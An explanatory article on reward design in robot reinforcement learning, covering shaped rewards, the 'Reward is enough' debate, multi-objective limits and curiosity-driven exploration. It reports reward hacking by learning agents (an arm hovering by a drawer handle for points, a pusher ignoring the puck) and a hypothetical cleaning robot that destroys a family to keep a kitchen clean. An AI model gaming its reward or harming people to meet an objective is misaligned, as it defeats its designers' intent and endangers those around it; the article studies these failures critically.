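# How general reward functions might let robots learn varied skills and generate their own rewards

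## What are a reward function, a skill and a general objective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a number that scores what it does. Roboticists use it to train machines to walk, grasp and assemble things, and they usually write a new scoring rule by hand for each task. To avoid this, some researchers since the early 1990s have asked whether a single rule that isn't specific to any task could lead a robot, in the right surroundings, to learn many useful abilities, and whether the robot could then produce further scoring rules for itself. People still contribute something to every such system, but what they contribute varies a good deal.

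### A robot arm learns to open a drawer

A robot arm is learning to open a drawer. Several times a second, it receives an observation, such as a camera image and the angles of its joints. Its policy, the learned rule that picks an action based on what the robot observes, then chooses a small movement of the hand. The arm moves, which changes what it observes next. After each step, a reward function assigns a number, called the reward, to what the robot did or brought about. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 when the drawer comes open and 0 at every other step. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

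They do not add up at face value. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long survey of the field, defines the return as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes late rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84, so the quicker route wins by a little. The same number sets how far ahead the training looks. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, a γ of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. An arm that needs ten seconds to reach, grip and pull would then find its success worth 0.006. So a person has to choose γ too, with some idea of how long the task takes.

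Most methods also learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation. A hand closed around the handle and a hand waving near the ceiling both earn an immediate reward of 0, but the first has a much higher value. Training can use these estimates to make the policy more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than the value function predicted.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis match these two quantities to a distinction from animal psychology. Primary rewards, such as food, act through processes that evolution hard-wired. Secondary rewards are learned, when something that predicts primary reward comes to work as a reward itself. For the drawer robot, the 1 for an open drawer is primary, and the rise in value as the fingers close on the handle is secondary. The robot learns secondary rewards from its own experience,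 but only after it has received some primary reward.

A skill is a repeatable behaviour with a recognisable outcome. A robot arm has the skill of opening a drawer if it can do so reliably on demand; opening it once by luck isn't enough. A single policy can have many skills if it takes a goal as an input alongside the observation, so that the same network produces different movements for "drawer open" and "drawer shut".

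Much of the practice takes place in simulation, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, where the robot can make many attempts without breaking anything. Sim-to-real transfer means taking a policy trained in simulation and running it on a physical robot, where the friction, lighting and delays never quite match the model. A vision-language-action model is a type of policy that uses a large neural network to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

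### Why a reward for each task is costly

*Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (2023) tested the plain version of the drawer reward on a real robot arm. The arm had to turn its hand, grasp the handle and pull, using all seven dimensions of its action space, and it earned the reward only if the drawer opened at least halfway. After each success, the arm pushed the drawer shut along a preset path, which someone also had to program.

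This is a sparse reward, meaning that it is zero in almost every situation, so an untrained robot hardly ever earns it. Suppose random movement hooks the handle once in a thousand attempts, and then pulls it the right way once in every thousand times it is hooked. The robot then succeeds about once in a million attempts. At twenty seconds per attempt, the first success would take about 230 days of continuous practice. Until then, every attempt earns the same reward of zero, so the robot can't learn which ones came close. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Asayesh, Darani and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems with random movement on a real robot, including unsafe motions, dropped objects and frequent resets by hand. Demonstrations do not always solve the problem. In the paper's simulated tool-hanging task, which can take 600 steps, an established method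 that mixes demonstrations into its training data finished with a success rate of zero.

The usual remedy is a shaped reward, which adds credit for signs of progress. *Text2Reward* (2023) gives a typical example for opening a cabinet drawer. The program penalizes distance between the gripper and the handle, speed, and, very slightly, large actions. It gives credit for how far the drawer has moved relative to its target and adds a bonus once the drawer is open. Each term has a weight that a person or a program must choose.

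Rewards are easy to choose badly. Suppose an attempt lasts up to 200 steps and the arm takes 60 to reach the handle. The arm earns 1 for each step its hand spends near the handle and 50 for opening the drawer, which ends the attempt. If it opens the drawer at step 80, it earns 20 for the steps near the handle plus 50, for a total of 70. If it hovers beside the handle until time runs out, it earns 140. Good training will therefore teach the arm to hover. This is called reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (2022) describes a similar problem in a task where a robot had to push a puck. The policy soon matched the hand position in the picture of the finished task, regardless of where the puck was.

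There is a mathematical repair. Murphy describes potential-based shaping, in which the designer gives every situation s a score Φ(s), such as closeness to the handle, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The robot gains reward when it approaches and loses reward when it backs away. Over a whole attempt, the extra terms cancel except those at the start and end, so circling or hovering earns nothing and the best policy for the shaped reward is still the best policy for the original one. This guarantee does little to ensure that training will find that policy quickly. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) reports that methods with this guarantee often do worse than training on the hand-made hints alone.

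Their own method trains two policies side by side, one on the hints alone and one on the hints plus the true task reward. It puts more weight on the true reward whenever the second policy performs worse than the first on the actual task. With this method, hints written by non-experts led to expert-level performance. Asayesh and colleagues take their hints from a policy that imitates demonstrations, and scale them so that a failed attempt can earn at most about two thirds of the reward for success. In the example above, such a cap would have made hovering earn less than succeeding. Both methods make a shaped reward safer to use, but a person must still define success for every new task.

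Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to write a reward function for an agent in a small grid world. The agent should stay fed for as many steps as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy clearly differed from what they wanted. They tended to score how good each situation looked by itself, whereas the algorithm adds the scores up over time. If being hungry but not thirsty scores as high as being fed, for example, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink. A household robot would need hundreds of such rules, in a setting far more complex than a grid world.

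### Three things called a "general" reward

People who hope for something more general than a separate rule for each task have different things in mind, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One proposal is to give the robot a single fixed reward for its whole life and rely on a rich environment to make it learn varied skills. For example, a house robot rewarded only for keeping its battery charged, in a house where the chargers are in drawers, would have to learn to open drawers, and perhaps also to find its way around and stay out of people's way. In an empty room with a charger on the floor, it would learn to sit still. The proposal is based on what Murphy calls the reward hypothesis, which says that whatever we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one number. Murphy notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and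 purposes".

Curiosity is the best-known example of an objective that specifies no task. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced artificial curiosity to reinforcement learning in the early 1990s, proposed rewarding an agent for reducing the errors in its own predictions. Barto and colleagues stress that the reward is for improvement, not accuracy. A robot arm that cannot yet predict what happens when it pulls a drawer handle earns reward by pulling it until it can. After that, pulling the handle earns no more reward, so the arm has reason to try something else. The rule doesn't mention drawers or favor them over other objects, such as a squeaky hinge.

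People also call a reward function "general" if it can score performance on any task someone describes. The reward then depends on a goal g as well as on the situation. In the strictest version, it is 1 if the robot has reached g and 0 otherwise. Murphy gives a graded version for a camera image and a written goal. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, and another turns the sentence into a list of the same length. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which measures how nearly they point the same way. A single image is often not enough to judge progress, so MineCLIP, a model for the video game Minecraft, scores the last several frames against goals such as shearing a sheep. A reward model is a network trained to score how well a robot is doing at a described task.

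A general objective is a single reward rule that names no particular task. Curiosity fits this definition exactly. The battery reward comes close, since it names one outcome but not how to reach it. The judge needs a description from someone before it can serve as an objective, so people don't have to write a formula but still have to choose what the robot should do.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

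Curiosity is an intrinsic reward, meaning one computed from the agent's own learning, predictions or control. A reward for success at an assigned task, like the reward of 1 for an open drawer, is extrinsic. The terms come from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake. The two kinds of reward are harder to distinguish than they seem.

Barto and colleagues argue that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can't be told apart by whether they come from inside or outside the agent, because all reward signals arise inside it. The brain produces even the reward signal for food. What a reward depends on doesn't clearly separate the two kinds either, since the reward from food depends on how full the animal is and the reward from curiosity depends on what happens in the world. Barto and colleagues also reject the idea that intrinsic reward is only secondary reward, learned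 because exploring once led to a meal. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that link.

Their alternative is based on evolution. Animals find both eating and playing rewarding because both helped their ancestors to reproduce, though playing helped less directly and less certainly. On this view, rewards lie on a continuum from extrinsic to intrinsic, depending on how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to reproductive success. For a robot that ought to fetch cutlery, a reward for having the fork in its hand would be at the extrinsic end, a reward for opening a drawer would be somewhere in the middle, and a reward for learning how handles behave would be near the intrinsic end.

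Some researchers still distinguish sharply between extrinsic and intrinsic motivation. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, cite an account in which the two depend on different machinery. Extrinsic motivations monitor the state of the body, while intrinsic ones monitor how much information the brain is gaining. This account is still similar to the less sharp view, since both hold that the benefits of intrinsic motivation come later and less directly. The sharper distinction is useful to engineers because an extrinsic reward for opening a drawer requires some way to detect that the drawer is open, while a curiosity reward requires only the robot's own predictions and its later sensor readings.

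### Three ways a robot might generate its own rewards

Reward generation means that the agent or its training system produces new reward functions, without a person writing each one. The term covers quite different amounts of independence.

In the most modest version, a robot picks goals from a space that somebody has provided. Sigaud and colleagues write the reward function as R(h, g), which takes the history h of what the agent has observed and done and a goal g from a set G, and returns a number. They call an agent autotelic if it generates its goals entirely by itself, and teachable if others can influence the choice. For example, G could be every drawer opening from 0 to 40 centimetres, and R could be 1 whenever the drawer ends within a centimetre of the goal. The robot can set itself 12 centimetres today and 31 tomorrow, and in a sense it has a new reward each time. But a person fixed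 both G and R, so the robot can't set itself the goal of folding a shirt. Sigaud and colleagues therefore distinguish a more demanding case, in which the process also produces new goal spaces, so that a robot might move on from how far the drawer is open to how the things inside it are arranged.

A robot's training system can also write the reward function as a program. A language model wrote the drawer code in *Text2Reward* this way, after seeing a few examples. Code can reward anything a program can measure, a far larger range than 0 to 40 centimetres. But this code looks up the exact position of the handle and the target position of the drawer, which it can do because it runs in a simulator built to include both. A physical robot would have to estimate the handle's position from its cameras, and someone would have to tell it the drawer's target position.

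Finally, an outer learning process can change the reward function while the robot learns from whichever one it has. For example, Barto and colleagues had a computer search through thousands of candidate reward functions for the one whose agents did best. An agent in such a system never chooses its reward, just as an animal doesn't choose to find sugar sweet. The search needs a fitness function, an outside measure for judging each reward function. In that experiment, the researchers wrote the fitness function themselves, and it gave one point each time the agent ate.

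## Could one reward in a rich world produce every skill?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case for a single fixed reward. Its hypothesis is that abilities such as perception, memory, language and social skill all serve the single goal of earning a high total reward in some environment. If so, an agent that does well enough on one reward will have all these abilities, and nobody needs to write a separate objective for each.

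The first example in "Reward is Enough" is a squirrel whose only reward is not being hungry. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. None of these abilities is part of the reward, but a squirrel without them would go hungry more often.

A second example is a kitchen robot that earns reward for cleanliness, perhaps as a score from a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen. The robot must tell clean plates from dirty ones, handle them, and remember where they go. It would also benefit from understanding conversation, which can help it predict the next mess, and from persuading small children to make less mess.

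As with the battery reward, the argument depends on the world being difficult. In a real kitchen, with clutter, glare and burnt-on food, the robot loses reward for each ability it lacks. Silver and colleagues therefore think the choice of reward matters little. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it might have to find beaches, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and eventually build a company.

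### A weak claim and a strong one

The paper makes two claims, and the evidence for them differs. The weak claim is that if an agent earns a high total reward in a demanding world, its abilities can be explained as means to that reward. The strong claim, which Silver and colleagues call a conjecture, is that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in such a world would acquire those abilities.

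The weak claim could easily become trivial. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that any fixed behaviour can be made to maximise reward by giving the agent +1 whenever it takes the action that the behaviour prescribes and −1 otherwise. To teach a robot to fold shirts this way, a person would already have to know every movement. Silver and colleagues make a more substantial claim, that abilities appear under rewards nobody designed to produce them.

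Supporters of the strong claim cite AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every earlier move. It discovered new openings and learned to balance attack against defence, and the same method learned different abilities in chess. They also cite robot arms that earned reward only for successful grips, yet learned to separate an object from its neighbours, adjust a poor grip and follow moving objects.

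However, Go is an easy case in one respect. Somebody wins nearly every game, so even a beginner's games contain useful rewards. The arm in the drawer example would practise for months before getting any reward. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they note that learning will fail in some artificial environments. They argue that when reward is scarce, an agent can also learn by predicting its observations, estimating future reward and watching others. This is a plausible research plan, but it leaves open whether a robot could learn fast enough.

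They also accept that some knowledge has to come before any experience. A newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has had time to learn about lions. Evolution gave the gazelle that knowledge, but a robot would have to get such knowledge from its designer.

### Would a demanding world produce the abilities people want?

An agent that is strong enough to change its world can remove the difficulty that made a skill useful. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) argues that the kitchen robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents, after which the kitchen would stay clean for good. The robot would still need to see and grasp, but it would not need to persuade children to be tidier.

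One could object that this reward was wrong, since no inspector would give a high score to a kitchen whose family had disappeared. Glukhov anticipates this objection. Someone has to build limits against such harm into the reward or the kitchen, and check them again when the family gets a parakeet or has a baby. The robot can't safely discover the limits by trial and error, because it would have to do the damage first. The objection doesn't refute the hypothesis about abilities, but it means people have to list harms instead of skills.

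In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander considers the ability to design reinforcement learning agents, which *Reward is enough* does not discuss. People can do this, so a general intelligence should be able to as well. Alexander asks whether any environment rewards this ability. If none does, reward is not enough for at least one human ability. The answer favours Silver and colleagues only if such an environment exists and people can design an agent good enough to learn in it.

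The only sure way to find out which skills a reward produces in a given world is to train an agent there and look at what it learns. One could argue that the pebble collector would benefit from designing better learning machines to find pebbles, so no special environment is necessary, but Alexander anticipates replies of this kind and asks how anyone could know. The same doubt applies to robot skills. We can easily imagine that a reward for cleanliness would require conversation, but the robot might find a way to earn it without talking.

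### One number for several aims

A kitchen robot should be quick, quiet, cheap to run and careful with glasses. Silver and colleagues say that a single reward number can represent a weighted combination of such aims. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue for keeping a separate reward for each aim, because some good compromises would not score highest under any choice of weights.

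Suppose the robot can follow three routines. One scores 10 for floors and 0 for dishes, another scores 0 for floors and 10 for dishes, and the third scores 4 for each. Many households would choose the balanced routine. But if the weights for floors and dishes add up to 1, one of the lopsided routines always earns at least 5, while the balanced one earns 4.

A designer can solve this by rewarding the robot at the end of the day with the lower of its two scores. The balanced routine then scores highest. The reward is still one number, but it now depends on the whole day, and someone had to work out that the household wanted balance. Absolute priorities are harder. If no amount of cleaning can justify any risk to a child, no single number can express that rule. A large penalty for risk comes close, but if the risk is small enough, the reward for cleaning will outweigh it.

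Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that receives only the combined number has no basis for adapting when the aims change. If the household stops caring about clean floors, such a robot has to learn again from scratch, whereas one that had tracked floors and dishes separately could switch almost at once. They accept that a single number is enough for acquiring knowledge, for imitation and for basic language.

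Vamplew and colleagues also point to animals, which have separate drives for food, water, social contact and the avoidance of pain. An animal needs to respond to pain immediately but can tolerate hunger for hours or days. Silver and colleagues can answer that all these drives serve reproductive success. Vamplew and colleagues agree that evolution has one objective, but argue that an individual animal learns from its many drives, not from a count of its descendants.

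### Which goals can a reward express?

Whether a reward can express a goal is a separate question from whether pursuing it produces skills. Most theorems about what rewards can express concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step, not on earlier ones. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events. For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

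In their smallest interesting example, a robot wipes the bathroom and then the kitchen, using either a red cloth or a blue one in each room. Its owner doesn't mind which cloth goes where, as long as the robot uses a different one in each room.

- Red then blue must earn more than red then red, so in the kitchen blue must pay more than red.
- Blue then red must earn more than blue then blue, so in the kitchen red must pay more than blue.

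No Markov reward can do both. If the robot's record of its situation includes which cloth it used in the bathroom, though, the reward can be 1 for choosing the other one. Memory does not remove every limit. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that if two policies are optimal, any mixture of their actions is optimal too. No Markov reward can therefore make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

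Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for finite, fully known environments that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. Another of their theorems shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward suits them all. This result matters more for a robot that has to work in many homes, whose designer may therefore need to know where it will work.

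In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories (sequences of observations and actions) and gambles between histories. A Markov reward can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. The team also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

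Four of the conditions are standard in the theory of rational choice:

- **Completeness:** the preferences compare every pair of options, even if only to call them equal.
- **Transitivity:** they do not run in circles.
- **Independence:** a preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed with an equal chance of some third option.
- **Continuity:** if one option is better than a second and the second better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

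The fifth condition is new and concerns time. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, but may never reverse it. When all five hold, there is a reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where u(h) is the value of a history h, and t·h is the history that begins with step t and continues with h. Here the discount γ(t) can differ from step to step. The owner with two cloths breaks the fifth condition, because using red in the bathroom makes blue the better choice in the kitchen, and using blue makes it the worse one. Absolute priority for a child's safety breaks continuity.

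Limits on averages can break independence. Say a fast routine washes 80 plates a day and breaks 2 glasses, while a careful one washes 50 and breaks 1. The owner wants as many clean plates as possible with at most one broken glass a day on average, so the robot should use the careful routine. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot works. The fast routine then averages 40 plates and 1 broken glass a day, which is within the limit, so the robot should use the fast routine. No fixed penalty per broken glass would make the robot switch, because a penalty of more than 30 plates makes the careful routine better in both cases, and a smaller one makes the fast routine better in both.

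The dispute is then about whether such goals are reasonable. A defender of the reward hypothesis can say that the owner really wants a penalty per glass and hasn't thought it through. A critic can say that people set limits like this all the time, and that a theory of goals should cover them. Bowling and colleagues state what the hypothesis requires without declaring it true or false. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can also only encode goals whose values are all comparable, which excludes the goals of a family with no view on how much privacy to give up for a cleaner kitchen.

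A reward with a little memory can describe most everyday skills, such as opening a drawer, so these limits are not the main obstacle for such skills. Getting a robot to learn from such a reward is much harder.

### The same rewards on nine kinds of robot

In 2020, Hafner, Hertweck and colleagues tested how well one small set of rewards would work across different robot bodies in *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills*. They wrote rewards for standing upright, lifting a foot, turning and walking, and used them on nine types of legged robot, including a real four-legged one. The reward definitions, the learning algorithm and its settings were the same for every robot. The robots could compute every reward from their own sensors. For example, the reward for standing was high when the torso was level and still.

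The same rewards led to different behaviour in different robots. In simulation, a six-legged robot learned to walk forward in about 170 attempts of 20 seconds each, a little under an hour of practice. The two-legged robots needed 1,100 to 1,200 attempts but then walked at least twice as fast. One with arms learned to swing them for balance, and others on passive wheels learned to skate. A three-legged robot reached only a centimetre per second. Silver and colleagues count the body as part of the environment, so these results are a modest example of one reward producing different skills in different environments.

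The real robot learned to walk forward from scratch in about 130 attempts, which took two hours including resets. The team programmed a procedure to return it to its starting pose, and someone had to turn it round by hand when it ran out of space.

Hafner and colleagues gave each skill its own handmade reward, so they did not test whether a single reward produces many skills. They came closest in an experiment that rewarded a robot only when it came within half a metre of a target one to three metres away. With this reward alone, none of the three simulated robots had learned the task after 20,000 attempts, or more than 110 hours. When the robots also practised standing, walking forward and walking backward, each with its own reward, they learned these skills and the target task together. This took about 800 attempts for the robots with four or six legs and about 2,000 for the one with two.

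Walking is useful for reaching a target, as the weak claim says, but the reward for reaching the target did not teach the robots to walk. The robots struggled because they so rarely earned any reward. Their world was only a bare floor with a target on it, but adding more objects would probably not have made the reward easier to earn.

### Demonstrations first

Most developers of leading robot models in 2026 avoid this difficulty by starting with examples from people. Zhang and Anwar, writing for a robotics group at the University of Southern California, describe vision-language-action models that train on thousands of hours of robot data. A robot that has copied many people opening drawers will sometimes open one itself, so reinforcement learning has some successes to build on.

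In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, a November 2026 essay, Vedder argues that robotics is following the path of language models, which first learn to imitate a huge body of human data and then improve through reinforcement learning. He places robotics in the imitation stage. Laboratories train on as many demonstrations as they can get, then refine the result with DAgger, a method in which people show the robot what it should have done in situations it reached by itself. He cites OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can make robots do basic tasks without further training. It trained partly on first-person recordings of people's activities and recordings of remote-controlled robots.

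Demonstrations also help specify the task. As Paxton (2026) points out in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics*, the instruction "put away the groceries" leaves out where the milk goes and which way the labels face. A single demonstration can show both. But people have to produce the demonstrations. According to Potter (2026) in *How to Train Your Robot*, the largest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, or pieces of text. Robotics has no comparable store of recorded movements.

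Vedder thinks that imitation won't make robots reliable enough, and that people can't keep correcting them on every new task. He sees getting reinforcement learning to work for robots as the big remaining problem, and expects the solution to be having robots practise in simulations built from real scenes before returning to the real world. So the use of reinforcement learning after demonstrations in manipulation is still partly a plan.

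Walking is an exception. Course slides from Stanford (2026) describe a method in which a "teacher" policy first learns by reinforcement learning in simulation, using information a real robot would lack, such as the exact friction of the ground. A "student" policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only the robot's own sensors. The demonstrations come from a machine, though people still build the simulator and write the teacher's reward.

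The success of imitation does not refute the weak claim. Silver and colleagues had already argued that imitation has limits, since a large set of recordings of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. If that's right, demonstrations can get a robot started, but it will need some kind of reward to go beyond what people have shown it. The strong claim is harder to defend, because developers who want a capable robot now do not rely on a single reward to produce its first skills.

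### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) restate the hope for agents that learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions. They want to replace experts' judgments of actions whose effects are not yet known with "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens in the world. For example, a person who eats a cake and says it was tasty gives a grounded reward, but a cook who only approves the recipe does not. They repeat the argument that one grounded reward might be enough for broad intelligence, but acknowledge that such a reward would not obviously give people a system they can steer.

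They propose letting the reward change with the user's goal. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and output a single number as the reward. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user could then say how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. Training would run on two levels, with the agent pursuing the measured signals while the system adjusts the choice of signals to satisfy the user. They hope that a little human feedback could guide much independent learning.

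This system is only a proposal, and it suits some tasks better than others. Step counts and exam results are already numbers, but a robot has no ready-made sensor for whether a drawer is tidy. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program and the paper's leading example of learning from experience, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written. It then generated a hundred million more through trial and error, using a proof checker to test whether each was correct.

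Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since co-founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating what it has learned. If they are right, a robot that has practised in Vedder's simulations will still have a lot to learn in somebody's kitchen.

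## Does rewarding curiosity teach a robot useful skills?

A curious robot gets reward for whatever it can't yet predict. At first it can predict almost nothing, so it doesn't have to wait months for its first reward. But many things in a kitchen are hard to predict but not worth learning about.

### Rewarding prediction errors

The simplest curiosity reward relies on a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe after each action. The reward is the squared difference between the predicted next state ŝ and the observed next state s′:

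r = ‖ŝ − s′‖²

Suppose the state consists of two numbers, how far the drawer is open and how high the hand is, both in centimetres. The model predicts 0 and 20. The drawer slides out to 3 and the hand ends up at 19, so the reward, which is the sum of the squared errors, is 3² + 1² = 10. The model then trains on what happened. If it predicts 2 and 19 for the next pull and the result is the same, the reward is only 1, so the arm now earns more by trying something new.

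Schmidhuber (1991) proposed an early version of this reward in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) adapted it to images in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. Predicting every pixel is hard, and many pixels are unrelated to the agent, so the researchers trained a network to infer which action the agent had taken from the images before and after it. To do this, the network only needs to encode the parts of the image that the agent's actions affect. A second network predicts the encoding of the next image, and the reward is proportional to its squared error.

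With curiosity as its only reward, an agent got through a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros. In a maze from the shooting game Doom, it learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls.

### Games that reward curiosity by design

A year later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents using curiosity as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games (*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, 2018). The agents never received the game score, which the team used only to evaluate them. The team also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive.

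The curious agents that used Pathak and colleagues' encoding outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels while practising in 2,048 copies of the game at once. A simulated robot with eight joints developed something like a walk.

The game Breakout shows why rewarding curiosity can work. Each brick the ball removes leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the original wall, which the agent has seen many times. An agent that seeks surprises therefore hits bricks and avoids dying. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers build games to lead players through new experiences, so that seeking novelty often raises the score. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, however, curious agents could do worse than random ones.

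Kitchens aren't designed this way. Dropping a glass has a less predictable result than putting it away, and the kitchen doesn't reset itself afterwards. Random play is also a weak baseline, so the Atari results provide little evidence about whether curiosity would teach a robot household skills.

### The noisy-television problem

Suppose a television in the kitchen shows static. The world model can't learn to predict the next pattern, so its prediction error stays high and the robot can earn reward forever by watching, which is known as the noisy-television problem. Pathak and colleagues give the similar example of leaves moving in a breeze. Their encoding is meant to ignore the static and the leaves because the robot's actions don't affect them.

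That does not help when the robot's own actions produce the noise. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that might keep running into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce.

Burda and colleagues tested curiosity rewards in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest from the start. The agent never found that room without a curiosity reward, but typically learned to reach it every time once one was added. The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning with both of the encodings they tried, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal.

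### Rewarding progress instead of error

One remedy, which Schmidhuber proposed in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), is to reward learning progress, meaning the fall in error. Suppose the error for the static stays at 1.0, while repeated pulls lower the error for the drawer from 0.8 to 0.5. A reward for error favours the static throughout, but a reward for learning progress gives 0 for the static and 0.3 for the drawer.

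Progress is harder to measure than error. If the robot turns from the static to the drawer, its error falls from 1.0 to 0.5, though it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues dealt with this with an algorithm that gradually divides the robot's experience into regions of similar situations and actions, and keeps a separate list of errors for each. Within a region, it compares the average of roughly the last 25 errors with the same average 15 attempts earlier.

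The first experiment used a simulated robot that could make three kinds of sound, one of which had unpredictable effects. The robot began with the easiest sounds and moved on to the harder ones after about 3,000 actions. It learned the harder ones 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random.

This was a much smaller problem than predicting camera images. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. Newer methods try to provide one. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards improvement in the model, but still calls robust exploration near random noise an open problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests its method in a simple grid world where half the squares show fixed patterns and half show random ones.

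Many robotics researchers instead train several world models side by side and reward the robot where the models' predictions differ. With enough data, all the models predict the same average for static, so their predictions stop differing even though they are still wrong. Their predictions about the drawer differ only until the models have been trained on enough pulls.

### A robot dog on a play mat

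Oudeyer and colleagues also tested learning progress on a real robot in the Playground experiment. They put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with some toys. The robot could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch and bite. It chose each action by setting up to five numbers: two for the direction of the head, two for the strength and angle of the bash, and one for the depth of the crouch. After each action, it received three yes-or-no readings of whether it saw a toy, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. Its reward was its progress in predicting these readings.

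In the run they describe in detail, the dog began with random actions and hardly ever bit or bashed a toy. It then went through a series of phases:

1. It only turned its head.
2. It bit in all directions.
3. It bashed in all directions.
4. It looked around one of the toys.
5. It bit the toy that could be bitten.
6. It bashed the toy that could be bashed.

Nobody programmed this order. It partly reflects how much the robot had to learn for each skill, since looking depends on two numbers, biting on three and bashing on four.

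A run on the real dog could take most of a day, so the team recorded several thousand of its actions, built a simulation from them and ran the experiment 200 more times. The simulated dog went through a period of reliable biting in every run and a period of reliable bashing in 78%. In 34% of runs it followed the full pattern, in which it only looked around at first, and then did each action without aiming before doing it to the right toy.

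The designers programmed the three movements in advance, chose the sensor readings and stuck visual tags on the toys so that the dog could detect them. The dog couldn't walk, and it waited after each action until the toys were still, so that every attempt started from the same situation. It learned on its own which movement worked on which toy and where to aim. The team counted periods of frequent success but did not test whether the dog could later bite the toy on demand.

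### Curiosity about touch

A robot arm has a much larger space to explore, and most of it is empty. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a simulated arm for disagreement between its world models. The arm was at a desk with a drawer, a sliding cabinet, buttons, blocks and a ball, but it mostly stretched, because moving through the air in new ways gave it enough to learn about.

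In *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026) directed curiosity towards touch instead. Their world models predict both what the robot will see and the pattern of forces on its gripper. The reward is a weighted sum of the models' disagreements about each, and the team can set any weight to zero. The forces on a gripper in empty air are easy to predict because it touches nothing, so rewarding disagreement about touch draws the robot towards objects.

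In simulation, the robot learned to grasp an object without a task reward or demonstrations. When the reward left out touch, it rarely interacted with the object. With four objects on the table, the robot mostly grasped one of them when rewarded only for curiosity about touch. Adding a reward for curiosity about vision spread its grasps more widely, about as much as if it had split them equally between two objects.

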